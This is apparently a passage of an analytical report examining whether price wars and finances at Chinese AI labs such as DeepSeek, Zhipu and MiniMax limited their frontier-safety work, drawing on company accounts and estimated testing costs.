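Growth in usage can also require more chips. If a lab serves ten times as many tokens and its savings come entirely from using less compute per token, it needs no extra chips when unit cost falls by 90%. When unit cost falls by only 50%, it needs five times as many chips as before. A lab that cannot get them has to turn customers away or take capacity from training and testing.

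### The margins DeepSeek reported

On 1 March 2025, DeepSeek published figures for 24 hours of inference on V3 and R1, its reasoning model. According to The Decoder, the two models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for each H800 chip, which put the day's cost at $87,072. Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* reports that revenue would have been $562,027 if DeepSeek had charged R1's prices for every token. DeepSeek presented this as a profit of 545% of cost, which is equivalent to a gross margin of 84.5%.

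DeepSeek called its 545% cost-profit ratio theoretical. According to ThePrint's *China's DeepSeek claims theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545% per day*, its actual revenue was "substantially lower" because V3 was cheaper than R1 and DeepSeek charged for only some of its services. The calculation also leaves out research, training and most salaries. But DeepSeek needed to collect only about 15% of the theoretical revenue to pay for the chips that served its users, so R1's list price was far above the cost of running it, even if the company as a whole lost money.

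Later figures suggest the high margin was real, at least on paid use. The Standard's *DeepSeek's first seven month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan* relays a report by The Information, a technology publication, that DeepSeek's gross margin on API sales was 82.9% in the first seven months of 2026. Its company-wide margin was 44.6%, presumably because free chatbot users cost money to serve but bring in no revenue. OpenAI, which charged far higher prices, had a gross margin of 39% in the first quarter. DeepSeek's problem was its small revenue. OpenAI took in about 87 times as much in that one quarter as DeepSeek did in seven months.

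DeepSeek more or less planned its API margin. According to *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026), an article adapted from the Chinese outlet LatePost, Liang told investors in May 2026 that API sales should pay back the cost of equipment within ten months. Equipment that lasts five years would then bring in six times its cost, which is a gross margin of 83.3% if equipment is the only expense. Liang also said he saw no need to raise prices to maximize profit, so part of DeepSeek's low revenue was a choice.

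Not all other labs can do the same. Zhou says that most Chinese developers first choose a market position on performance and price, then check the cost. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion parameters per token, five times as many as DeepSeek-V2. A chip distributor tested K3 on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. At ordinary rental prices, the results imply a cost of about $17.70 to read a million tokens and write another million. That is more than three times DeepSeek's highest 2026 price for the same amount of text. Moonshot's costs on its own systems are probably much lower, but matching DeepSeek's prices could still be very expensive.

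### Rises and cuts in 2025 and 2026

The price war has not been continuous. During 2025 more companies stopped cutting prices, and four of the five start-ups (Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun) raised some of their API prices, according to TrendForce's *Rising Costs and Demand Drive China's LLM Price Jump* (2026). In February 2026, Zhipu raised the price of its coding subscription by at least 30% in China and its API prices abroad by 67 to 100%. At the time, heavy use was straining its systems and it was paying for more compute.

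Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed with price increases in March. Caixin's *Alibaba, Tencent Hike Cloud Prices as AI Boom Drives Up Hardware Costs* (2026) reports that Alibaba announced increases of 5 to 34% on several AI computing products, citing strong demand and higher hardware costs. Baidu's increases were similar. Tencent ended free trials of several models and raised the prices of two of its own by more than 400%, according to an AI-generated summary published with the article. In April, Tencent raised its AI computing prices by about 5%, and Zhipu raised the prices of its most advanced models by at least 8%.

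Many of these increases were in the price of renting chips, which adds to Alibaba's revenue but raises costs for any start-up that rents from it. TrendForce's *AI Compute Prices Rise Across China* (2026), citing the Chinese outlet Jiemian, says that higher compute prices were forcing mid-sized companies to cut research outside their core business. Managers could easily put biology evaluations in that category. The article doesn't mention safety, though, and the cuts it describes came from rising prices rather than a price war.

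Prices fell again in late May, when DeepSeek announced a permanent 75% discount on its V4 models and Xiaomi cut prices for its MiMo-V2.5 models by up to 99%. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) reports that in June Tencent took nearly 70% off one of its models, MiniMax halved the price of its new M3, and Alibaba offered its newest model at half price during a shopping festival. ByteDance also introduced a smaller video model at half the price of the standard version. Analysts told Jiang that models had become more alike and cheaper to run.

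The price cuts of May and June look less dramatic on closer inspection, because the 99% cut came from a maker of phones and cars that is not one of the nine developers, and Alibaba's was a temporary promotion. *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (Global Times, 2026) cites an unnamed insider who said DeepSeek's price was approaching the cost of the electricity alone. DeepSeek's reported margin of 82.9% makes this hard to believe, but that figure covers January to July, and most of those months came before the discount, so the margin in June and July may have been lower.

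DeepSeek soon changed direction. At the end of June it told customers that it would double its prices at busy times of day, according to Jiang's *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (2026). On 13 August it announced a much larger rise for V4-Pro, its flagship. Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *DeepSeek不再白菜价？*, gives the prices in yuan per million tokens:

| V4-Pro | Before 17 August | Busy hours | Other hours |
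|---|---|---|---|
| Input already in the cache | 0.025 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Other input | 3 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Output | 6 | 27 | 13.5 |

DeepSeek said it wanted to allocate resources more reasonably by moving work to quieter hours. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, adds that it was raising money and preparing to list its shares, so Liang had outside investors to satisfy for the first time. OpenAI was cutting the prices of two models, by 80% and 20%, under pressure from Chinese competition, according to Liu Sha's *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (2026). If competition had held DeepSeek's prices close to its costs, DeepSeek could hardly have charged 4.5 times as much for output while a far larger rival was cutting its prices. In September DeepSeek lowered some prices again with V4.1 Flash, and that cut did follow costs, because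 the model needs only a quarter as much fast memory for its cache.

DeepSeek later paid Concordia AI to assess version 0813 of V4-Pro, apparently the one it had launched with the August price rise. The higher prices and the paid safety testing came within a few months of each other, as the economic explanation would predict. But new investors, plans for a share listing and growing official pressure came in the same period, and any of these could also have led DeepSeek to commission the tests.

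### Whether API sales were large enough to matter

A price war can only reduce what a company earns, or could have earned, from the products it discounts. For the tech giants in 2024, that was very little. Baidu's cloud business earned 4.7 billion yuan in revenue in the first quarter, just before the price war. Only 6.9% of it came from AI models and other generative AI services, according to the AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants Bet Big on AI to Boost Cloud Business* (2024). That is about 324 million yuan. Baidu could have given away all of those services and still funded a safety team from its search advertising revenue.

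AI revenue has since grown despite the price cuts. In the first quarter of 2026, AI-related products brought Alibaba 8.97 billion yuan, or 22% of its cloud revenue, according to Xinhua's *오픈AI발 가격 경쟁에 중국 LLM도 가세...상용화 역량이 성패 가른다* (2026). Baidu's AI business took in 13.6 billion. These totals probably include much besides API sales, such as chip rentals, but they make it unlikely that low prices left the giants unable to afford frontier-safety work.

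The objection also holds for DeepSeek. It earned 475 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its 2025 figure, which suggests sales of perhaps 50 to 100 million yuan in 2025. Its net loss that year was 935 million yuan. If DeepSeek had charged twice as much and kept every customer, the extra revenue would have covered about a tenth of the loss at best. How much it could spend on safety therefore depended far more on its backers than on its prices. Zhipu and MiniMax, which publish their accounts, relied more on sales, so a price war could have hurt them more.

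But the objection leaves out two other ways a price war could reduce safety work. Most of the start-ups depend on investors, who put in money because they expect profits later. If investors think prices will keep falling, they may invest less or insist that their money go into a better model.

Low token prices also increase usage, which requires more chips. Caixin reports that Alibaba directed scarce computing capacity to services sold by the token as demand surged in early 2026. According to The Decoder, in early 2025 DeepSeek used all of its inference servers to answer users during the day and moved some to research and training at night, when demand fell. Any safety evaluation that needed those servers would have had to compete with training for the night hours, even though each paid token brought in several times what it cost to produce.

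## Revenue, losses and compute bills at Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong a day apart in January 2026, so outsiders can read their accounts. Both companies' losses far exceed their revenue. A commentary carried by the investor site Stockopedia blamed high research costs and "Darwinian price wars against deep-pocketed giants". It added that both were going public unusually early because tensions between China and the United States had reduced venture capital funding. The accounts support the point about research costs, most of which are compute. Price wars visibly affected Zhipu's margins but explain very little of its losses.

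### Where Zhipu's money went

The figures in this table are in millions of yuan and come from Zhipu's filings. The two latest are the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, issued under the company's former registered name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, and the *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), issued under its new name, Z.AI.

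| Period | Revenue | Gross margin | Research spending | Net loss | Cash at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 57 | 54.6% | 84 | 144 | 219 |
| 2023 | 125 | 64.6% | 529 | 788 | 1,249 |
| 2024 | 312 | 56.3% | 2,195 | 2,958 | 2,269 |
| 2025 | 724 | 41.0% | 3,180 | 4,718 | 2,259 |
| First half of 2025 | 191 | 50.0% | 1,595 | 2,358 | 2,552 |
| First half of 2026 | 954 | 26.4% | 2,131 | 2,072 | 3,994 |

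Zhipu's 2025 net loss overstates how much money the company used up. It includes 937 million yuan from a rise in the book value of special rights held by early investors and 558 million yuan from shares awarded to staff. Without these items and the cost of listing, the loss was 3.18 billion yuan, almost exactly what Zhipu spent on research.

Compute made up 17% of Zhipu's research spending in 2022 and about 72% in the first half of 2025, or roughly 1.15 billion yuan. In that half-year, Zhipu spent 36 million yuan on compute to serve its customers, less than it spent on research compute in an average week. Staff pay gives a rough indication of compute's share in the first half of 2026. Zhipu paid all its employees, including sales staff, 482 million yuan, so at least 77% of the research budget went on something other than pay, presumably mostly compute.

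Sales paid for very little of this. Before the listing, investors had put more than 8.36 billion yuan into Zhipu over eight funding rounds, about twelve times its total revenue from the start of 2022 to June 2025. At the end of October 2025, it had 8.9 billion yuan in cash, short-term investments and available bank credit. That would have lasted 27 months at the rate it was using cash earlier that year, although Zhipu would have had to borrow a good part of it.

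Zhipu also spent money on things other than training. In 2024, the year the price war began, it spent 387 million yuan on sales and marketing, more than its entire revenue. In the first half of 2026 it agreed to pay 360 million yuan for a company that owned little except property and equipment, and 292 million yuan for a majority stake in an AI infrastructure firm. This spending may have been sensible, but a company that can make it can also afford a few safety evaluators. One per cent of Zhipu's research spending in that half-year was 21 million yuan, enough to employ about 43 people for six months at its average pay, but not to buy chips for them as well.

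The simplest economic explanation, that the lab cannot pay for safety work, fits Zhipu badly even before its listing. The explanation that rivals' training runs keep raising the minimum cost of a competitive model fits better. Zhipu's research budget grew almost fortyfold between 2022 and 2025, but if that minimum grew about as fast, the lab never had much to spare for safety. An outsider who looked only at the budget would have expected safety to get a growing share.

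### The API business and the price war

Zhipu sells its models in two main ways. It installs them on a customer's own machines (on-premise deployment), which suits banks and public bodies that want to keep their data in-house. It also sells access over the internet, mostly through its API. Price cuts in 2024 directly affected the API business. The next table shows the two businesses separately, again in millions of yuan. Second-half figures are the full-year totals minus the first half.

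| Period | API revenue | API gross margin | On-premise revenue | On-premise gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 18 | 28.6% | 27 | 62.6% |
| Second half of 2024 | 30 | −11.7% | 237 | 66.4% |
| First half of 2025 | 29 | −0.4% | 162 | 59.1% |
| Second half of 2025 | 161 | 22.4% | 372 | 44.4% |
| First half of 2026 | 825 | 24.6% | 129 | 37.9% |

Zhipu's API margin fell by 40 percentage points between the first and second halves of 2024, just after the company had cut the price of one model from 5 yuan to 1 yuan. This is strong accounting evidence of damage from the price war, and it supports the premise that price cuts left developers with thin margins.

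But the price war hurt Zhipu's API business, which was tiny. If all of Zhipu's API sales in the second half of 2024 were at a fifth of the old price, and customers would have bought just as much at the old price, the cuts lowered its revenue by about 122 million yuan, or 9% of its research spending in those six months. The true loss was surely smaller, because low prices attracted some of that usage. On-premise customers provided 99% of Zhipu's gross profit in 2024, and the price war had not yet affected margins on those sales.

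Zhipu's overall gross margin has since fallen from 56.3% to 26.4%, mostly because of a change in what it sells rather than a price war. API sales, which have lower margins than on-premise installations, grew from about 15% of revenue to 86.5%. The API margin itself rose. On-premise margins fell, which Zhipu attributes mainly to higher delivery costs and a different mix of products.

In January 2026 Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, told Bloomberg TV that extreme competition in China had pushed prices down, according to CGTN (2026). He presented this as an advantage abroad, where Zhipu charged a seventh as much as its rivals. Within weeks Zhipu began raising prices. By the end of August its average API price had roughly doubled since the start of the year, and usage had grown more than fortyfold.

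Zhipu also reports that its cost per token fell by 80% over the first half of 2026. If the price rise and the cost saving had both applied to the whole API business for the whole period, its gross margin would have been above 90%, not 24.6%. The saving probably came late in the period, or covered only the traffic Zhipu had moved to its new cluster of Chinese-made chips.

### MiniMax's accounts

MiniMax reports in US dollars and earns most of its revenue outside mainland China. It had no revenue in 2022. The table gives later figures in millions of dollars, from its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

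| Period | Revenue | Gross margin | Loss before tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.5 | −24.7% | 269 |
| 2024 | 30.5 | 12.2% | 465 |
| 2025 | 79.0 | 25.4% | 1,872 |
| First half of 2025 | 30.4 | 12.1% | 402 |
| First half of 2026 | 116.6 | 17.9% | 358 |

MiniMax's gross margin improved throughout the price war, to 23.3% for the first nine months of 2025 and higher for the full year. MiniMax relied mainly on consumer apps at the time, so cheap tokens from DeepSeek or Alibaba threatened it less directly than they threatened a company selling tokens. Its apps had thin margins because customers spent little. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, a reading of both prospectuses, found that the average customer of MiniMax's AI companion app spent only $5 in nine months.

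MiniMax's margin nearly halved in six months, from about 34% in the second half of 2025 to 17.9% in early 2026. The 34% is calculated by subtracting the first half of 2025 from the full year. MiniMax instead compares the 17.9% with 12.1% a year earlier and credits more efficient infrastructure for the increase. Over that year, sales to developers and businesses rose from 30% to 63% of revenue, so MiniMax was moving into the market where prices were under most pressure just as chip rental costs were rising. It may be a better example of a squeeze than Zhipu, although the squeeze came two years after the price war began.

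MiniMax's losses need the same correction as Zhipu's. As MiniMax became more valuable before its listing, it had to record the rising value of investors' preferred shares as a loss, which probably explains most of the $1.87 billion loss for 2025. Without such items and share awards, its loss more than doubled from $139 million in the first half of 2025 to $293 million in the first half of 2026, even though the headline loss shrank.

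The increase came from research spending, which rose from $124 million to $297 million between those two half-years. MiniMax attributes this mainly to cloud services for training. Total pay for its 568 employees was $69 million. MiniMax has no training clusters of its own, according to ChinaTalk, and rents compute from a changing list of Chinese and Singaporean suppliers. Zhipu's five largest suppliers in 2025 were also cloud companies.

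For a lab that rents its chips, a shortage of money is hard to distinguish from a shortage of compute. A month of biology tests adds to the lab's rental bill, whereas running them on chips it already owns means that jobs have to wait. The bill can still be small. One per cent of MiniMax's research spending in early 2026 was about $3 million, enough to pay about 24 people at its average rate for six months. MiniMax held $1.32 billion in cash and investments at the end of June.

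### What the two companies told investors about safety

According to Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025), Zhipu earmarked about 70% of the proceeds for research on general-purpose models between 2026 and 2028. The rest was for its sales platform, partnerships and working capital. The plan had no separate line for safety, so Zhipu did not promise investors that it would spend a fixed share of their money on it. Zhipu could still pay for safety work out of the 70%, and most companies don't itemize a research budget in a share offering.

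After its stock market listing, Knowledge Atlas Technology named twelve main risks, including dependence on outside suppliers of compute, tougher competition, tighter regulation and the loss of key researchers. Neither that list nor an August list of fourteen risks mentioned that someone might use the company's models to cause a disaster, or that the company might lose control of one. The first list did mention artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task, but only the risk that it might not arrive. Both lists were summaries, and companies write such lists to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. They are therefore a fairly good guide to which dangers the company expected to cost shareholders money, but a poor guide to what its engineers worry about.

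Zhipu presented itself as the safety-minded Chinese lab. ChinaTalk notes that it was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. Signatories pledged to set limits for severe risks and publish a framework for managing them. Zhipu signed in May 2024, the same month as its price cut. Signing took little money, so it doesn't prove that Zhipu could fund safety work, but it suggests that managers weren't ignoring severe risks simply because prices were falling.

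MiniMax's prospectus focused more on content and consumers. According to ChinaTalk, the company acknowledged some legal risk from misuse of AI companions but was otherwise optimistic about a future in which everyone has one. MiniMax also hired outside contractors to moderate content. This is spending on content safety, which regulators and app stores demand, but moderation does not test whether the company's next model could help an attacker.

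Neither company gave investors a safety budget or a count of safety staff. In June 2025, 657 of Zhipu's 883 employees worked in research and development, and some of them may have worked on severe risks. Zhipu also bought model evaluation services from suppliers, so a count of safety staff would not have covered all of its testing.

### Before and after the money

The stock market listings of Zhipu and MiniMax provide a rough natural experiment. Both labs received a great deal of money at known dates, so if a lack of money had been holding back their safety work, that work should have grown soon afterwards.

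Zhipu's January listing raised HK$5.0 billion (4.5 billion yuan), enough to fund about 17 months of research at its 2025 rate of spending. On 13 July it sold new shares for another HK$31.4 billion (27.2 billion yuan), enough for more than six years of research at the rate of early 2026. MiniMax raised nearly HK$16 billion that same week from shares and convertible bonds, enough for over three years of its research. Caixin Global's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026) reported in June that Zhipu wanted to raise 15 billion yuan more from a listing in Shanghai, mainly to develop models, and that MiniMax was exploring a similar move.

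Zhipu spent the first wave of new money quickly. It received its 4.5 billion yuan and increased its bank loans by 1.5 billion, yet its cash rose by only 1.7 billion. So about 4.3 billion yuan went out in six months, some of it as advance payments for compute. Zhipu also owed suppliers 1.43 billion yuan in computing fees at the end of June, twice as much as in December. Very little of the new money went into hiring. The number of permanent employees fell from 1,094 in December 2025 to 981 in June 2026. Research spending was 537 million yuan higher than in the first half of 2025, while total pay, including share awards, was slightly lower. This pattern matches the racing version of the explanation, in which new money goes into training.

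Zhipu's safety work still grew, from a thin earlier record. In 2022, when Zhipu had 57 million yuan in revenue, it and researchers at Tsinghua University tested their GLM-130B model for social bias and toxic language, which is closer to content safety than to frontier-safety work. Zhipu's results for 2025, published after the January listing, contained no account of safety testing. The results published on 31 August 2026 include several pages on it.

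According to Zhipu's interim results, the company and several outside security teams had been testing its models since the launch of GLM-5.2. Before releasing a model's weights, they repeatedly tried to bypass its safeguards, used the successful attempts to strengthen its filters, and had outside specialists assess how well it could perform high-risk tasks. Only verified security researchers and institutions can use the most sensitive hacking abilities. The GLM-5.3 evaluation, the strongest in SemiAnalysis's count, came out in August.

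A simple before-and-after comparison supports the economic explanation at Zhipu, but the order of events fits it less well. By 30 June, before the July share sale, Zhipu and its partners had used its models to find 2,436 software vulnerabilities in 269 projects, some of them more than 20 years old. They did this while the company was running through its cash quickly and its compute bills were piling up. The January money could still have helped, but if a shortage of money had been the main obstacle, it would be odd for Zhipu to start this work in the first half of 2026.

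A change in the models' abilities is a more obvious trigger for safety testing. Zhipu reports that its model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of cybersecurity skill, ahead of leading American models. A developer whose model has some hacking ability has much more reason to test whether that ability is dangerous.

Zhipu also had a commercial interest in finding old flaws in widely used software, which makes the world safer and also advertises its product. It was running pilot projects in several fields, including law and finance, and reported that cybersecurity was progressing fastest. Zhipu openly acknowledges the commercial benefit, arguing that safety is not just a compliance cost and that business customers decide whether to adopt a model based on outside confirmation of Zhipu's work.

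The safety work described in Zhipu's August results is correspondingly uneven. Cyber risk gets most of the detail, and there is nothing specific on biological misuse. The results also set out a plan for each generation of models to build the training environments for the next, with less and less human involvement. This plan bears directly on loss of control, and Zhipu responds by committing to have people keep judging the risks and outside institutions evaluate the models. So safety work grew most in the area where customers might reward it. That fits the version of the explanation in which labs neglect safety because it earns nothing, but a rich lab would have the same incentive.

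MiniMax is a useful comparison because it received its funding at the same times. Its results of 26 August, six weeks after the second wave of funding and more than seven months after the first, contain no account of safety work. It earned 61% of its revenue outside mainland China, so exposure to foreign customers doesn't by itself seem to produce safety reporting. MiniMax has since reportedly withheld some capabilities of its M4 model. If the reports are right, the company gave up something that customers might have paid for, which is a stronger sign of restraint than a page of test results. It is weak evidence about funding, though, because withholding a capability takes few staff or chips once someone has noticed that it is dangerous.

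The new money is hard to single out as a cause of the safety steps Chinese labs took that autumn, because pressure on them over safety was also growing at home and abroad. Competition had not eased. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026) described Zhipu as facing growing pressure from Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot. Moonshot, which took no part in the January listings, and Tencent, which had never been short of money, also took safety steps that autumn. Since a newly rich start-up, a privately funded one and a giant all acted in the same season, they were probably responding to something other than their finances.

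## What a frontier-safety programme costs

Zhipu had money it could have spent on safety, but the economic explanation also depends on safety work being expensive enough to strain a lab's budget. Labs rarely publish their safety budgets, so the best evidence on prices comes from organisations that are paid to test models. It suggests that a basic programme would cost a start-up like Zhipu about 2% of its research budget. Several things missing from Chinese labs' public record would cost almost nothing.

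### What testing organisations spend

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, made a rough estimate of the cost of safety testing based on two organisations. METR is an American non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, and Apollo Research is a British group known for testing whether models deceive people. Alexander guessed that METR spends $5 million a year and Apollo $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large lab to do similar work itself, because companies pay higher salaries than charities. He estimated that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1%.

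Alexander's guess for METR was too low. The tax filing in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* shows that METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, and it has hired more researchers and senior managers since, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). The correction makes little difference for a large American company. But a Chinese start-up would pay about as much for the same tests out of a far smaller budget, so Alexander's ratio doesn't apply to it. The table compares these sums with the 3.18 billion yuan that Zhipu spent on research in 2025, converted at 7 yuan to the dollar.

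| Annual budget | Dollars | Yuan | Share of Zhipu's 2025 research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, actual spending in 2024 | 8.2 million | 58 million | 1.8% |
| Apollo Research, Alexander's guess | 15 million | 105 million | 3.3% |
| Testing inside a large American lab, Alexander's allowance | 25 million | 175 million | 5.5% |

Zhipu would notice a bill of this size. But the first two budgets pay for whole organisations, which do more than one lab would need. METR, for instance, also studies how far AI is automating software engineering. FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit, secured more than $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). That money also pays for building up the AI safety field and may have to last several years.

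### The price of each part

Staff costs are the easiest to estimate. Zhipu's average pay in early 2026 was about 1 million yuan a year, including share awards. Someone who can design a realistic hacking or biology test would probably cost more, perhaps 1.5 million. Twenty such people would cost 30 million yuan a year and equal 3% of Zhipu's research and development staff in mid-2025.

Among dangerous-capability evaluations, a threat simulation costs much more than a fixed set of questions because testers ask novices to attempt the main steps of, for example, a mock biological attack. Some novices have the model's help and some don't, and the testers compare how far they get. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading American developers, describes threat simulations as a more direct estimate of the danger.

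Grants give some idea of what a specialist study costs. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of just over $10 million that has paid for at least two rounds of projects, including a study of how much AI helps people attack industrial control systems, so a single study must cost far less than that. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has announced its first 60 grants for alignment research from a total of £27 million, which is at most £450,000 each on average, or about 4 million yuan. If a specialist evaluation costs about as much as one of these research projects, 20 million yuan a year would buy five.

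One percent of Zhipu's spending on research compute, at its early-2025 rate, is 23 million yuan a year. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for an Nvidia H800, this would rent about 190 chips continuously. That is ample for question sets but less so for tests in which an AI agent spends hours trying to break into a network. Tests of this kind are driving the rise in compute bills that Axios reported.

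Some outside testing costs the developer nothing. METR's filing shows that it earned nothing from services in 2024 and got 99.7% of its revenue from donations, so donors apparently paid for tests that helped some of the world's richest companies. Free testing may not last, since Apollo Research (2026) reports fast-growing demand for its evaluations and has become a company with a public-benefit mission.

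A Chinese lab may find it harder to get help from Western charities, but anyone can test an open-weight model. CAISI, the American government's testing body, finished assessing Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after its release (CAISI, 2026). Within China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the state-affiliated research body CAICT all run safety evaluations. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) notes that the quality of these evaluations is sometimes unclear. But free tests after release can't help a lab decide whether to release a model. For that, the lab has to give testers early access and probably pay them.

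The budget below leaves out security, which here mostly means preventing the theft of a model's weights. Labs seldom disclose what they spend on it. A lab that plans to publish its model's weights gains little safety from guarding them, except while it is still testing the model or if it decides not to release it. Such a lab would pay for much of this protection anyway, to keep its methods from competitors.

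### The cost of waiting

Delay could cost more than all the other parts. People at AI labs told Alexander that the true cost of testing was about ten times his figure, or 1% of training costs, and that most of it came from complexity, personnel and delay.

Zhipu's accounts allow a rough estimate of what it would lose by delaying a new model. In early 2026 its revenue was about 159 million yuan a month, at a gross margin of 26.4%. If the new model would raise sales by half, each month of delay would cost about 80 million yuan in revenue but only about 21 million in gross profit, because Zhipu would also avoid the cost of serving the extra demand. The loss would be larger if customers went to a rival in the meantime and stayed there.

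Delaying training itself can be much more expensive. Liu Xiaojie reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards, and that OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards. Zhipu could waste up to 275 million yuan if it stopped all its research computing for a month and still had to pay for it, but in practice it would use most of those chips for other work.

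A lab can also shorten the wait by testing before the model is finished. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had run its evaluations on an earlier version of its flagship model and then confirmed the automated results on the final version.

### A budget for a start-up of Zhipu's size

The following illustrative budget covers 20 researchers, 1% of research compute and 20 million yuan of outside testing. Figures are in millions of yuan a year, calculated by doubling those in Zhipu's half-year accounts. For 2026, research compute is taken to be all research spending other than pay.

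| | Early-2025 rate | Early-2026 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 researchers at 1.5 million each | 30 | 30 |
| 1% of research compute | 23 | 33 |
| Outside testing | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 73 | 83 |
| Share of research spending | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| Share of revenue | 19% | 4.4% |

At the early-2025 rate, the same programme looks trivial as a share of research and crushing as a share of revenue. The reason is that Zhipu was spending 8.4 yuan on research for every yuan it earned, which makes any part of its research look 8.4 times as large when compared with sales:

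safety ÷ revenue = (safety ÷ research) × (research ÷ revenue) = 2.3% × 8.4 = 19%

A year later the programme costs more, but its share of revenue has fallen by more than three quarters because Zhipu's sales have grown fivefold.

For a lab funded by investors, the programme's share of research spending is a better guide to affordability than its share of revenue, because it shows how much other work the lab would have to give up. In late 2025 Zhipu had enough cash and credit for 27 months. A safety programme costing 73 million yuan a year would have shortened that by about two weeks. The share of revenue would matter if investors stopped paying. The lab would then have to rely on sales, and could afford neither this programme nor most of its other research.

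The budget could be too low. Multiplying all of it by ten, as Alexander's contacts did with his figure, gives 730 million yuan at the early-2025 rate, or 23% of research spending, which would be a serious expense for any start-up. But this would count some costs twice, since the budget already includes a research team. A delay also costs Zhipu far less than it costs a company with OpenAI's sales. On the assumptions above, adding two one-month delays a year would bring the early-2026 total to about 125 million yuan, or 3% of research spending.

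Twenty specialists in dangerous-capability testing may also be hard to find in China at any salary. Given the budget, it is hard to argue that Zhipu could not afford frontier-safety work, though it may have had better uses for the same people and chips.

### Safety steps that cost almost nothing

A lab doesn't need a team of 20 to write a safety framework, name a person responsible for severe risks, or publish the results of tests it has already run.

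A developer can draw on published material to write a safety framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers sample wording that anyone may copy, with gaps for a developer to fill in. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' published policies. The policy summary that DeepSeek published in December 2026 is 12 pages long, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). If three people, each paid 1.5 million yuan a year, spent two months on such a document, it would cost 750,000 yuan, or about 0.02% of Zhipu's annual research spending.

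Chinese companies have already promised most of these steps. In December 2024, 17 of them signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Seven of the nine developers took part: Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and, through its cloud subsidiary Volcano Engine, ByteDance. Moonshot and StepFun did not sign. The companies promised to appoint a leader responsible for AI safety, form specialised teams, and set out how they identify and reduce risks. They also promised to have experts attack their models to find weaknesses before each release or update, and to tell the public about potential risks.

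These promises resemble the Seoul commitments that Zhipu had already signed. But *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) notes that the Seoul text centres on red lines for severe risks, while the Chinese text asks only for "realistic safety risk baselines". For large models, the Chinese text gives priority to testing general abilities such as reasoning, and performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. It doesn't mention biological weapons or AI-assisted hacking. A company could keep most of these promises without running any dangerous-capability evaluations.

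The companies did not simply ignore the commitments. In summer 2025, 18 firms disclosed how they had put them into practice, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT Bi-monthly Update* (2025). But the cheap items were slow to follow:

- **A written framework.** The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which gathered evidence until 3 June 2026, found that Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published one. All three had signed the December commitments, and Zhipu had also promised a framework in Seoul two years earlier. DeepSeek published its summary two years after signing.
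- **A responsible person.** The index also found no clear governance structure at any of the three. DeepSeek has since set up an ethics committee with a chair. Some firms may have named a leader in their 2025 disclosures.
- **Results already in hand.** Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its latest flagship was the same version on which it had run its final safety evaluations, which implies that it had results to publish. CAICT tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 and put nine of them in its medium-risk category. ChinAI notes that CAICT's reports leave most results anonymous. The SemiAnalysis count shows how rarely the companies publish results of their own.

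AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* judged in 2025 that no Chinese company had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, though it called compliance patchy worldwide. It also emphasised DeepSeek's absence from a second round of Chinese commitments that July. That absence is weaker evidence than it sounds because, according to the Chinese security news site Secrss, CAICT launched the new text with representatives of research institutions and planned to work with the signatory companies afterwards. The new text added a promise to guard against frontier risks.

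Lack of money does not explain these gaps well. A company that spends billions of yuan on research can pay three people to write a document, and Alibaba, which is far richer than Zhipu, had not published a framework either.

### Cheap documents and costly obligations

A frontier-safety document is cheap to write but expensive to carry out. Once a lab publishes a threshold, it needs staff and chips to test whether each new model has crossed it, and it may then have to hold back a model that was very expensive to train. Naming a responsible executive also gives regulators and journalists someone to blame. Singer suggests that red lines could be politically risky too, since they could look too restrictive when the Chinese government wants to show that it welcomes AI.

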